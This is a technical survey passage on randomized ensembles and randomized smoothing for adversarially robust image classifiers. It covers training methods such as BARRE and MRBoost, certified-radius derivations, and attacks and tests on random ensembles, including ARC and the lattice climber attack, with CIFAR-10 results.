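BARRE, short for "Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles", is the method of Dbouk and Shanbhag. It trains one network at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged:

1. Train the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Start the next network as a copy of the latest one, and give all members equal weights.
3. For each batch, find the changes that do the most damage to the current draw, including the new network. Update only the new network on the altered images.
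4. Every few passes through the data, recompute the weights. With two or three members, check the short list of candidates that must contain the best weights. With more, attack the draw repeatedly and shift weight away from the members it fools most, much as Meunier and colleagues do.
5. Return to step 2 until the ensemble is large enough.

The new network starts with the same failures as the one it copies, so any difference between them must come from step 3. Unlike boosted adversarial training, that step also attacks the new network itself, which keeps that network's risk from rising to 1.

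Dbouk and Shanbhag compared robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three network designs, using an attack designed for randomized ensembles, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the max norm. The fixed ensemble in the comparison, MRBoost, is trained to be robust when its members' scores are summed.

| Rule | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 | Networks run per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 42.0% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 1 |
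| Draw, members trained independently | 45.8% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 1 |
| Draw, BARRE | 47.4% | 49.9% | 52.1% | 1 |
| Draw, BARRE with four members | 46.4% | 49.4% | 52.1% | 1 |
| Summed scores, MRBoost with four members | 46.3% | 49.4% | 52.2% | 4 |

The draws in the second and third rows have five members for ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1 and four for ResNet-18.

BARRE beat the single network by 3.4 to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.8 to 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain does not depend on BARRE's training method, since drawing from independently trained networks already gave 2.7 to 3.8 points. An operator who already has several adversarially trained networks can get that much without further training.

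With four members, BARRE and MRBoost were almost equally robust, but BARRE needed only a quarter of the computation per query. MRBoost was 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images, and slightly more robust with two or three members. MRBoost sums its members' scores, so an operator can't infer from this comparison how well a vote that counts labels would have performed.

The fairest comparison for a randomized ensemble may be one larger network. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a larger adversarially trained network can match MRBoost's robustness at the same computation, but it does worse than BARRE. Picking one of five ResNet-20 networks at random for each query takes 81 million operations and had a robust accuracy of 47.4%, while a single MobileNetV1 takes 312 million and had 46.2%. However, the randomized ensemble has to keep all five networks in memory and takes longer to train.

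#### How training for different failures can go wrong

Gaps are small in practice, so a training method can easily lose more robustness in the members than it gains from the gap. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, independent training keeps the individual members most robust. BARRE gives up some of that robustness for a wider gap, and with ResNet-20 the draw still scored about 1.6 points higher.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's rule of thumb for limiting this loss is that when an ensemble has *m* members, the next member's risk should be at most (1 + 1/*m*) times that of the latest. The second member may have up to twice the risk of the first, but the fifth should have at most 25% more than the fourth. Only the limit for the second member is strictly necessary.

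Training an ensemble for one voting rule and using it with another also causes problems. A network that is weak alone can improve a sum of scores by correcting the others on a few inputs, but in a random draw it has to answer some queries by itself. When Dbouk and Shanbhag drew at random from five MobileNetV1 networks trained with MRBoost, the best weights they found gave the last network zero weight. On CIFAR-100, an equal draw from four MRBoost networks was slightly less robust than one adversarially trained network (24.0% against 24.2%), but better weights raised the ensemble's figure to 25.7%.

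Weak attacks can mislead both training and testing, because the members may only appear to fail on different changes to the input. Several early methods used rules of thumb to encourage diversity, and later attacks showed that the resulting ensembles were weak. An operator should therefore measure the gap with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns one network into a vote over noisy copies of the input. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and finds the label the network is most likely to give. The network can have any design. It can even be drawn at random from several members, because the robustness guarantee also covers random base classifiers.

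#### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a smoothed vote cannot change within a certain Euclidean distance of the input. If the network labels a share *p* of all noisy copies "panda", and *p* is above one half, that distance is at least

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share *p* of that distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(*p*). If the share of every other label is known to be at most *q*, the more general formula σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))/2 can give a larger radius.

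The proof for two classes compares the cloud of noisy copies around the original image with the cloud around the altered image, which is the same cloud shifted by the attacker's change δ. The proof assumes nothing about the network except *p*, so it has to allow for the worst possible arrangement of labels. In that arrangement, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates "panda" from "gibbon", with "gibbon" on the side the cloud moves towards.

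A share *p* of the original cloud lies on the "panda" side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from the original image. After the shift, the "panda" share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as the change is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

No larger radius can be certified from *p* and σ alone, because for any larger change there is some network with the same *p* whose vote would flip. If the network's boundary is flat, the certified radius equals the distance to it.

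#### A worked example

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so operators estimate a lower limit from a sample. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the network labels all 100 noisy copies "panda". The probability of this is *p*¹⁰⁰, which is 0.001 when *p* is 0.933, so the operator can say with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.933. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

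Larger samples increase the radius only slowly, even if every copy gets the same label:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit for *p* | Certified radius at noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Disagreement among the copies reduces the radius much more than a small sample does. If only 95 of 100 copies get the label "panda", the lower limit falls to about 0.845 and the radius to about 0.51.

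The full procedure of Cohen and colleagues picks the label to test from one sample, usually of 100 noisy copies, then calculates a lower limit for that label's share of the votes from a new sample, usually of 100,000. Using one sample for both steps would bias the estimate upwards, because the most common label in a sample leads partly by chance.

The result gives a radius in the Euclidean norm, which becomes much smaller when converted to the max norm. For Gaussian noise, the max-norm radius is the Euclidean radius divided by the square root of the number of input values (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025, table in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*). A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.75 becomes about 0.0135, or 3.5 brightness steps. Certifying the usual budget of eight steps at noise 0.5 would require about 27,000 copies, all in agreement.

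#### Abstention

The procedure that certifies a radius abstains, returning no label, if the lower limit for *p* is one half or less. Cohen and colleagues also give a procedure that needs less computation and returns only a label. It compares the counts of the two most common labels and abstains if the lead could easily be due to chance. With 100 copies, two labels and an error limit of 0.1%, the leading label needs at least 67 copies.

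Abstentions are uncommon on ordinary images if the sample is large enough. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues found that the procedure that needs less computation abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can cause many more abstentions. The certificate guarantees only that the right label stays ahead within the radius, and near the edge its share of the vote may be barely above one half. A change to the input that brings the share that low will make the procedure abstain most of the time without producing a wrong certified label. The operator needs a plan for such inputs, because a spam filter that delivered every message on which the vote abstains would let the attacker's spam through.

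#### Noise lowers accuracy

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. *Certified accuracy* at a radius is the share of test inputs that the vote labels correctly with at least that radius. These are the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, with the best noise level they tried for each radius:

| Euclidean radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise |
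|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A change of Euclidean length 1 could alter a thousand pixel values by 8 brightness steps each, or a hundred by 25.

The network also has to learn to recognize noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 at noise 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was 63.4% with noisy training images and 8.4% without them. The lower figure is worse than guessing among ten classes because abstentions count as failures. Operators can therefore rarely add smoothing to an existing network without further work. Some systems avoid retraining by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

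### The guarantee belongs to a fixed vote

The certificate applies to the label that would win a vote over all possible noisy copies. That vote is deterministic, since the same input always has the same winner. The operator can only estimate the winner from a random sample, which is the only source of randomness in the answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore state separately that the ideal vote is constant within the radius and that the sampling procedure reports a false label or radius at most 0.1% of the time.

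Answering with a single noisy copy gives much weaker protection than a vote. Suppose the network labels 80% of noisy copies "panda" at noise 0.5. The ideal vote then always answers "panda" within a radius of 0.42 around the original image. A single noisy copy gets the wrong label 20% of the time without an attack, and close to 50% of the time if the attacker moves the image almost 0.42 in the worst direction.

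A single noisy answer does have a guarantee of its own. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, prove that an attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε can raise its error rate by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

At noise 0.5, this is 20 percentage points for a budget of 0.25, 38 for 0.5 and 55 for 0.75. In the worked example, the vote's label could not change within a budget of 0.75.

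Both guarantees hold because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby inputs overlap, so label probabilities change only gradually as the input moves. The bound for a single answer also requires that the attacker cannot predict the noise, since known noise would make the classifier deterministic. The certificate does not require this, because the ideal vote does not depend on any particular noise sample. The success of smoothing is therefore evidence for averaging over a neighbourhood of the input, not evidence that random answers protect a classifier. A vote does this averaging better than a single draw whenever the right label has a clear majority.

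The remaining sampling error matters for some uses. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes a competing approach that limits how fast a network's output can change, which gives certificates with no chance of error. It argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. An attacker who submits the same input many times gets many chances at a false certificate.

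### Replacing fresh noise by a fixed set

An operator can remove the remaining randomness by drawing a set of noise samples once and reusing it for every query. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove when this preserves robustness. Their theorem covers any classifier that uses random numbers, so it applies both to noise added to the input and to the random choice of a classifier from an ensemble.

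The construction draws *t* sets of random numbers, runs the classifier with each of them, and returns the majority label. For each input, consider the random classifier's error probability at the worst change the attacker can make. The theorem requires a margin η between 0 and one half, a failure probability δ, and

$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

samples, where |*A*| is the number of changes available to the attacker. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, the fixed vote's adversarial risk is then at most δ plus the share of inputs whose worst-case error probability is ½ − η or more.

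Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, so the vote is safe on inputs whose worst-case error probability is below 40%. If the random classifier's worst-case error probability is 10% on four fifths of the inputs and 30% on the rest, its risk is 14%, while the fixed vote's is at most 1%. If the 30% rises to 45%, the random classifier's risk is 17%, and the theorem guarantees only that the vote's risk is at most 21%. Fixing the randomness helps on inputs where the random classifier is right by a safe majority but can hurt on the others, as can any switch from drawing a classifier at random to taking a vote.

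This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the fixed samples, because the proof covers every available change at once, which is also why it requires so many samples. In the max norm at 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image can change by up to eight steps in either direction, allowing up to 17³⁰⁷² possible changes. With η at 0.1, the formula gives about 87 million samples. Its constant of 100 is larger than necessary, but a direct calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, still gives more than 400,000.

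The proof gives no guarantee for a few hundred fixed samples, and Cohen and colleagues' certificate does not provide one against an attacker who knows the noise. The certificate's 99.9% confidence assumes that the noise is independent of the input, but such an attacker can pick an input for which that particular set of samples gives a wrong majority. With fixed noise, the certificate is valid only for inputs chosen without knowledge of the noise, such as a test set.

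Ahmadi and colleagues prove a similar result for certified radii. If a random procedure gives an accurate radius clearly more than half the time at every input the attacker can reach, the median of enough fixed runs is accurate too.

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network in which random, untrained filters make up three quarters of the first layer. The original method draws new filters for every prediction. They instead fixed eleven sets of filters, trained a separate network with each, and took a majority vote.

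| Attack (budget 8/255, max norm) | Vote of 11 networks with fixed filters | Vote of 30 runs with fresh filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| FGSM, a one-step gradient attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Fixing the randomness evidently did no harm here, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, because one side had eleven trained networks and the other had one. The attack results also look unreliable, because both votes were more accurate under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. This suggests that AutoAttack was not working properly against a majority vote. Eleven networks are also far too few for the theorem to apply.

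### What smoothing certifies in recent work

Researchers have extended smoothing beyond small changes to pixel values. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions that certify against changes to a limited number of input values, rotations and shifts of an image, and tampering with the training data. The paper applies smoothing to a majority vote of several networks, which combines both meanings of "ensemble".

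Ensembles help because averaging several networks makes the label less sensitive to the particular noise. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison at noise 0.5, smoothing an ensemble raised certified accuracy from 41.4% to 48.4% at radius 0.5 and from 21.8% to 29.5% at radius 1.

Hong and colleagues use different amounts of noise for different pixels, so that unimportant pixels can take more. If pixel *i* gets noise multiplied by *s*ᵢ, the vote is constant for every change δ that satisfies

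$$\Big\|\Big(\frac{\delta_1}{s_1},\dots,\frac{\delta_d}{s_d}\Big)\Big\|\le R.$$

The protected region is now an ellipsoid instead of a ball. If *R* is 0.75 and the multipliers are 0.5 and 2, the region extends 0.375 in one direction and 1.5 in the other. The largest ball that fits inside has a radius of only 0.375, so comparing such results with older ones requires checking whether the new results are for the ball or the whole region. Hong and colleagues report a relative improvement in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% over earlier methods at large radii. The formula also requires the same noise settings for the original and the altered image, so choosing settings separately for each image requires a further proof, which Hong and colleagues set out to provide.

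Computation remains the main obstacle. In tests by Lin and colleagues on a data-centre graphics processor, standard certification took 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about two minutes for an ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took over 11 minutes.

Lin and colleagues cut these times to 0.7, 10.8 and 1.4 seconds by replacing the noisy copies with a formula. They approximate the network near the input with a linear function, calculate how noise would spread the network's scores, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to the result. On CIFAR-10, they report a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1, using a network trained without noisy images.

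These figures are hard to accept as certificates for a vote over real noisy copies. When Lin and colleagues sampled 100,000 noisy copies per image at the same noise level, standard smoothing without noisy training certified only 8.4% at radius 0, so the two results cannot describe the same vote. The fast method's confidence limit covers the error from sampling the fitted distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. An operator who needs a guarantee should treat the fast method's result as an estimate.

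In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a language model looks for attacks in network traffic and takes a majority vote over 20 noisy copies of each record. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points. A valid certificate should produce this result, but the gap is weak evidence of how cautious the certificate is. The attacks were designed against a different model and then transferred to this one. Accuracy under attack also excluded records that the system misclassified without an attack, while certified accuracy counted them as failures.

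### Compute, guarantees and consistency

The table compares the constructions available to an operator who has either *M* trained members or one network trained on noisy inputs. The error limits are usually set at 0.1%, and lower limits require more noisy copies.

| Construction | Network runs per query | Guarantee under attack | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote of *M* members | *M* | With two classes and the right threshold, risk no higher than the draw's | Yes |
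| Random draw from *M* members | 1 | Risk no higher than the worst member's | No |
| One noisy copy | 1 | Limited rise in the error rate | No |
| Vote over fresh noisy copies, label only | 100 to 10,000 | At most a 0.1% chance of a label other than the ideal vote's | Almost, apart from abstentions |
| Vote over fresh noisy copies, with a radius | 10,000 to 100,000 | No change of label within the radius, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate | Almost, though the radius varies slightly |
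| Vote over a fixed set of noise samples | One per sample | None in practice, since the proof needs hundreds of thousands of samples or more for images | Yes |

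## Testing against an attacker who knows the members

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because attacks can miss adversarial examples. The usual attacks on random draws once missed so many that an ensemble could appear 15 points more robust than a single network while being less robust. A sound white-box test first attacks the average over draws, then adds attacks designed for mixtures, and finally estimates how many adversarial examples they could all have missed.

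### Attacking the average over draws

The obvious attack on a random rule runs PGD against whichever member happens to answer. One step then pushes the image towards member A's boundary and the next towards member D's, and the steps partly cancel. *Expectation over transformation* instead attacks the average loss over all the random choices *t* that the rule might make:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(h_t(x'),y)\big].$$

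*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) recounts that the method began as a way to make adversarial examples that survive real-world changes to the image. When noise is added to the input, the attacker estimates the average gradient from a sample of noisy copies. With a finite ensemble, the attacker doesn't need to sample, because they know the weights and can add up all the members' gradients.

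A defence looks stronger than it is when the attack averages the gradient over too few draws. Suppose the gradient at one pixel has a mean of 0.2 over the draws and a standard deviation of 1, with a normal spread. Under a max-norm limit, PGD uses only the gradient's sign. That sign is right 58% of the time with one draw, 84% with an average of 25 draws, and 98% with an average of 100. Over ten steps of 2/255, the one-draw attack moves the pixel in the damaging direction by at most about 3/255 on average, while the 100-draw attack nearly always reaches the limit of 8/255. If robust accuracy keeps falling as the number of draws per gradient rises, the sample is still too small.

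To compute the final score for a finite ensemble, the tester should run every member on the altered input and add up the weights of the members that classify it correctly. For a classifier randomized by noise, the tester should score the altered input on fresh noise draws that the attack did not use.

These problems became widely known in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described *obfuscated gradients*, which give an attack no useful direction even though damaging changes to the input exist. They identified randomness as one of the causes. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the three researchers got past most of the defences of the time by dealing with each cause separately. One of these defences, which applied random transformations to the input, had won a 2017 competition. A later defence built on the same idea, Barrage of Random Transforms, lasted three years before other researchers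 broke it. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, now uses randomness at prediction time as a reason to exclude a defence.

An attack described as "adaptive" may also be weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

### Averaging losses, scores or labels

Adversarial risk measures the total weight of the members that return a wrong label. That total changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker who knows the weights can instead average the members' losses, or average their scores and take the loss of the result.

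The averages can rank two altered images in the wrong order. In this two-class example, three equally weighted members each give a probability for the correct label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average loss | Loss of the average score | Error of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First altered image | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
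| Second altered image | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.88 | 0.91 | 1/3 |

Both averages favour the second image, although it fools only one member and the first fools all three. One very confident error raises the average more than three narrow ones. Pinot and colleagues recommend averaging the raw scores rather than the losses. That may help in practice, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that in both cases the gradient is a sum of the members' own gradients with positive weights. Both attacks therefore search for a change that fools all the members at once, and can fail when no such change exists.

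### A change that PGD misses

In this example, two linear members have equal weight, and the correct label for an input at (0, 0) is "yes". The first member outputs "yes" as long as *x*₁ is below 0.9, and the second as long as *x*₂ is below 0.9. The attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most 1. Moving it to (1, 0) makes the first member wrong, and moving it to (0, 1) makes the second wrong. Making both wrong would take a move of about 1.27, so the draw's true accuracy under attack is 50%.

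PGD on the average loss finds no adversarial example. At (0, 0), one member's gradient points right and the other's points up, so their sum points along the diagonal. The attack ends at about (0.71, 0.71), where both members still classify the input correctly, so the measured accuracy is 100%.

More steps would not help, because this point has the highest average loss within the budget. With the usual logistic loss, the average is 0.60 there and 0.54 at (1, 0). Restarts would lead back to the same point. In two dimensions, a random start might land on a damaging point, but with thousands of pixels this is very unlikely.

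Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that with linear members, each step of this attack is the same as a step against a single "auxiliary" classifier whose weights blend those of the members. Here that classifier's boundary is diagonal, unlike any member's. They also give a case in which two members' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel exactly, so PGD never moves. A training method that pushes the members' gradients apart can therefore raise the measured robustness without making the ensemble more robust.

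### ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC ("Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers") to avoid this failure by taking the members one at a time:

1. Sort the members from the heaviest weight to the lightest, and start with no change to the input.
2. For the current member, find the nearest decision boundary and the direction towards it. A linear member has an exact formula for both. For a neural network, replace the network by a linear approximation around the current image. Then, for each rival label, divide the current label's lead by the size of the lead's gradient. The smallest result marks the nearest boundary.
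3. Add a push in that direction to the change found so far. Make the push large enough to fool this member if its boundary is within reach, and scale the total change back to the allowed size.
4. Run all members on the result. Keep the new change unless it raises the draw's accuracy.
5. Go on to the next member. For neural networks, repeat the whole pass many times with small steps.

On the two linear members, ARC first moves the input to (1, 0), which fools the first member. It then tries a point near (0.11, 0.99), which fools only the second. Both points give 50% accuracy, the lowest possible.

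Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear members and two classes, ARC finds an allowed change that fools at least one member whenever such a change exists and every member labels the original input correctly. The guarantee does not cover how many members the change fools, and it does not extend to neural networks. ARC takes little compute, and with 100 classes, checking only four rival labels made it more than 14 times faster without weakening the attack.

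### What ARC left of boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 for their mixture of two networks, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. Their test was careful by the standards of the time. They used the exact average over the two networks and 100 attack steps, five times as many as in training, and checked that the attack had converged.

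Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new mixtures by the same recipe with five network designs. They did not retest the original networks, but PGD on the average loss gave their versions much the same apparent gain. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the max norm:

| Design | One adversarially trained network | Mixture, PGD on the average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
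| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Under ARC, all five mixtures were less robust than the single network. With ResNet-20, an apparent advantage of 15 points became a deficit of 5. The same happened with Euclidean budgets and on three other image datasets. On ImageNet at 4/255, the mixture appeared to raise robust accuracy from 24% to 36%, but its robust accuracy under ARC was only 20%. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the weights, robust accuracy under ARC was always highest with all the weight on the first network.

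The calculation that rules out the original 55% would also have revealed the problem here, without a new attack. The ResNet-20 mixture puts about 90% of the weight on the adversarially trained network, so its robust accuracy can be at most about 46.5%, far below the measured 61.1%.

A random start weakened the PGD attack on ResNet-20, raising robust accuracy from 61.1% to 62.8%, and ten restarts raised it to 63.0%. The restarts kept the image with the highest average loss, which was often not the image that fooled members with the most total voting weight.

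Dbouk and Shanbhag found an even larger error with three networks trained by DVERGE, a method that encourages members to fail on different changes. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when they were altered to fool another network, but almost none when they were altered to fool that network itself. Choosing one of the three at random with equal probability gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the average loss, about as good as one adversarially trained network, but only 14.9% under ARC.

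### The lattice climber attack

ARC has the opposite weakness and can miss a change that fools several members at once. If both boundaries in the linear example move from 0.9 to 0.7, a single change can then fool both members, but only in a tiny region around (0.71, 0.71). PGD on the average loss moves directly to that region. ARC fools the first member at (1, 0), then moves to about (0.39, 0.92), which fools only the second, and stops.

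| Position of the boundaries | Highest possible error of the draw | PGD on the average loss | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

With the boundaries at 0.7, a tester who relied on ARC would report a matching-penny gap of one half when the true gap is zero. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues rotated two linear members from facing the same way to facing opposite ways, and each of the two older attacks outperformed the other over part of that range of angles.

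They set out two requirements for an attack on a mixture. An attack is *effective* if it raises the error whenever some allowed change can. It is *maximal* if no allowed change fools every member the attack fools and at least one more. PGD on the average loss meets neither requirement, even with linear members and two classes. In that setting, ARC is effective but not maximal.

A maximal attack may miss the best change. Suppose one change fools members A and B, another fools C, D and E, and no change fools members of both groups. An attack that stops at A and B is maximal, although the second change fools more members.

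The lattice climber attack gets its name from the way sets of members that one change can fool form a hierarchy, with larger sets above smaller ones. It climbs this hierarchy by growing a pool of fooled members:

1. Start with an empty pool and put the members in some order, such as heaviest first.
2. Add the next member to the pool, and run PGD to look for one change that fools the whole pool.
3. If PGD succeeds, keep the member and the change. If not, drop the member and go back to the previous change.
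4. Stop after trying every member once.

The attack gets its guarantee from the loss it uses in step 2. For a linear member with score *f*(*x*) and a correct label *y* of +1 or −1, the reverse hinge loss is

$$\max\big(y\,f(x),\,0\big).$$

Each member's loss is zero when the member is wrong and grows with its confidence in the right label. The attacker minimizes the sum of these losses over the pool. Members that are already wrong add nothing to the sum, so the attack does not use its budget to make them more wrong. For linear members and two classes, the sum is also convex, so with enough steps PGD will find a change that fools the whole pool if one exists. The attack is therefore maximal, and so also effective, in this case.

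This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, so the version of the attack for them keeps any change that raises the random draw's error and rebuilds the pool from the members that are wrong at that point.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the attacks on mixtures from several training methods. They gave the older attacks an advantage, with up to 500 steps and five restarts for PGD and up to 200 steps for ARC, against 50 steps and no restarts for the lattice climber. These are the accuracies of five-member draws at a budget of 0.03 in the max norm, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

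| How the members were trained | PGD on the average loss | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| DVERGE | 35.3% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 42.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| BARRE | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| MRBoost | 46.3% | 46.7% | 41.5% |
| ADP, an early diversity method | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

On the four robust kinds of mixture, the lattice climber lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points more than ARC. ARC was often no better than PGD on these mixtures, which suggests that one change can usually fool several of their members. No attack was strongest in every case. PGD was strongest against ADP, and against eight members trained by GAL, another diversity method, it cut accuracy to 3.9%, while the lattice climber cut it to 15.9%. A tester should therefore run all three attacks and keep the worst result for each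 input.

The order of the members also affects how much the attack lowers accuracy. Five members have 120 possible orders, and trying ten at random gave an accuracy within 0.4 points of trying all 120. For the adversarially trained mixtures, with or without DVERGE, trying five random orders lowered accuracy by about 2 points more than trying a single order.

These results reduce the already small advantage of random draws. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that a mixture is often no more robust than a single network. Their main comparison is loose, because it compares a random draw from a five-member BARRE ensemble with a single network from a different paper, tested with a different attack. Random draws may still have a real advantage of a few points, but confirming it would require testing both sides with equally strong attacks.

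Training against a stronger test attack did not make the ensembles more robust. Random draws from ensembles of ResNet-20 networks kept 50.0% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 after training against PGD on the average loss, compared with 49.6% after training against the lattice climber and 46.5% after training against ARC.

### Bounding what the attacks missed

At each input, the loss from drawing a member at random is at least the largest total weight of members that any single tested change fools. It is at most the total weight of the members that an attacker can fool separately. If separate attacks fool four of five equally weighted members and the best joint attack fools three, the loss is between 0.6 and 0.8. The upper limit could be too low if the separate attacks missed a member that can be fooled. A certificate that no allowed change fools the remaining members rules this out.

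When the ensemble has few members, the tester can narrow this range by trying every larger set. In the example, the only set left to try is the four vulnerable members. Five members have 31 non-empty subsets and ten have 1,023, but twenty have more than a million. If the members are linear and there are two classes, a failed search for a joint change can prove that no such change exists, but for neural networks it is only evidence of that.

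*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) explains why exhaustive search works for a few linear members. With *n* members and *k* classes, each combination of answers corresponds to one region of the input space, so there are at most *k*ⁿ regions. If the members are linear, every region is convex, and a standard optimization method can find the point in it nearest to the input. The attacker checks which regions are within the budget and picks the one with the most weight on wrong answers. Five members and two classes give at most 32 regions, while five members and ten classes give up to 100,000.

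Perdomo and Singer prove that finding the best change is NP-hard when the number of members can grow, even with linear members and two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard when the members have equal weights. Each linear member is wrong when one linear inequality holds, so the attacker wants a point that satisfies as many inequalities as possible, which is a known NP-hard problem. Unless P equals NP, no fast attack can guarantee the best change for every ensemble, but a particular ensemble may still be easy to attack. For example, if some allowed change fools all the members, PGD on the reverse hinge losses gets as close to such a change as the attacker likes.

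#### Formal verification

A verifier can prove that no attack exists, which a failed attack cannot do. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) translates the networks, the attacker's budget and a target error rate into constraints for a general-purpose solver. Any solution is an attack. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no attack within the budget can reach that error rate on the tested images.

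The attacker picks at random from a list of changes to the images, and the attack's score is the error rate of the member it fools least. By the minimax theorem, the highest score any attack can reach equals the lowest adversarial risk possible when one member is drawn at random, with weights setting the probability of each. A proof that no attack reaches 0.4 would therefore show that some choice of weights keeps this risk below 0.4 on those images.

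The method works only on a very small scale. The published tests used two or three networks and two to four images at a time, each at most 10 × 10 pixels, whereas a CIFAR image has 3,072 values. The better of two solvers finished most cases within a minute, but some reached the two-hour limit. Nearly all the successful proofs were for a target error rate of 1, so they show only that the attacker cannot fool every network on every image.

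The solver's attacks are more useful for judging ordinary tests. In eleven cases, Gross and colleagues also computed the best attack on each network separately and applied it to the whole ensemble. The best of these attacks scored between 0.25 and 0.75, and choosing among them at random scored 0.33. The solver's joint attacks scored 1 in every case. Checking whether changes made for one member also fool the others is an easy first test, but it can miss most of the damage a joint attack can do.

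### Testing the fixed vote as hard

A comparison between a draw and a vote is fair only if both face strong attacks. A count of labels has no gradient, so a gradient-based attack can fail against the vote even when the vote isn't robust.

Devvrit and colleagues tested four ways around the problem:

- Attack the sum of the members' scores, as if the ensemble averaged scores instead of counting labels.
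- At each step, attack the weakest member, meaning the one that is still right but gives the correct label the lowest probability. Stop when the majority is wrong.
- Add up the members' separate attack objectives and follow the gradient of the sum.
- Apply one of these attacks to each set of members just large enough to decide the vote, and keep the best result.

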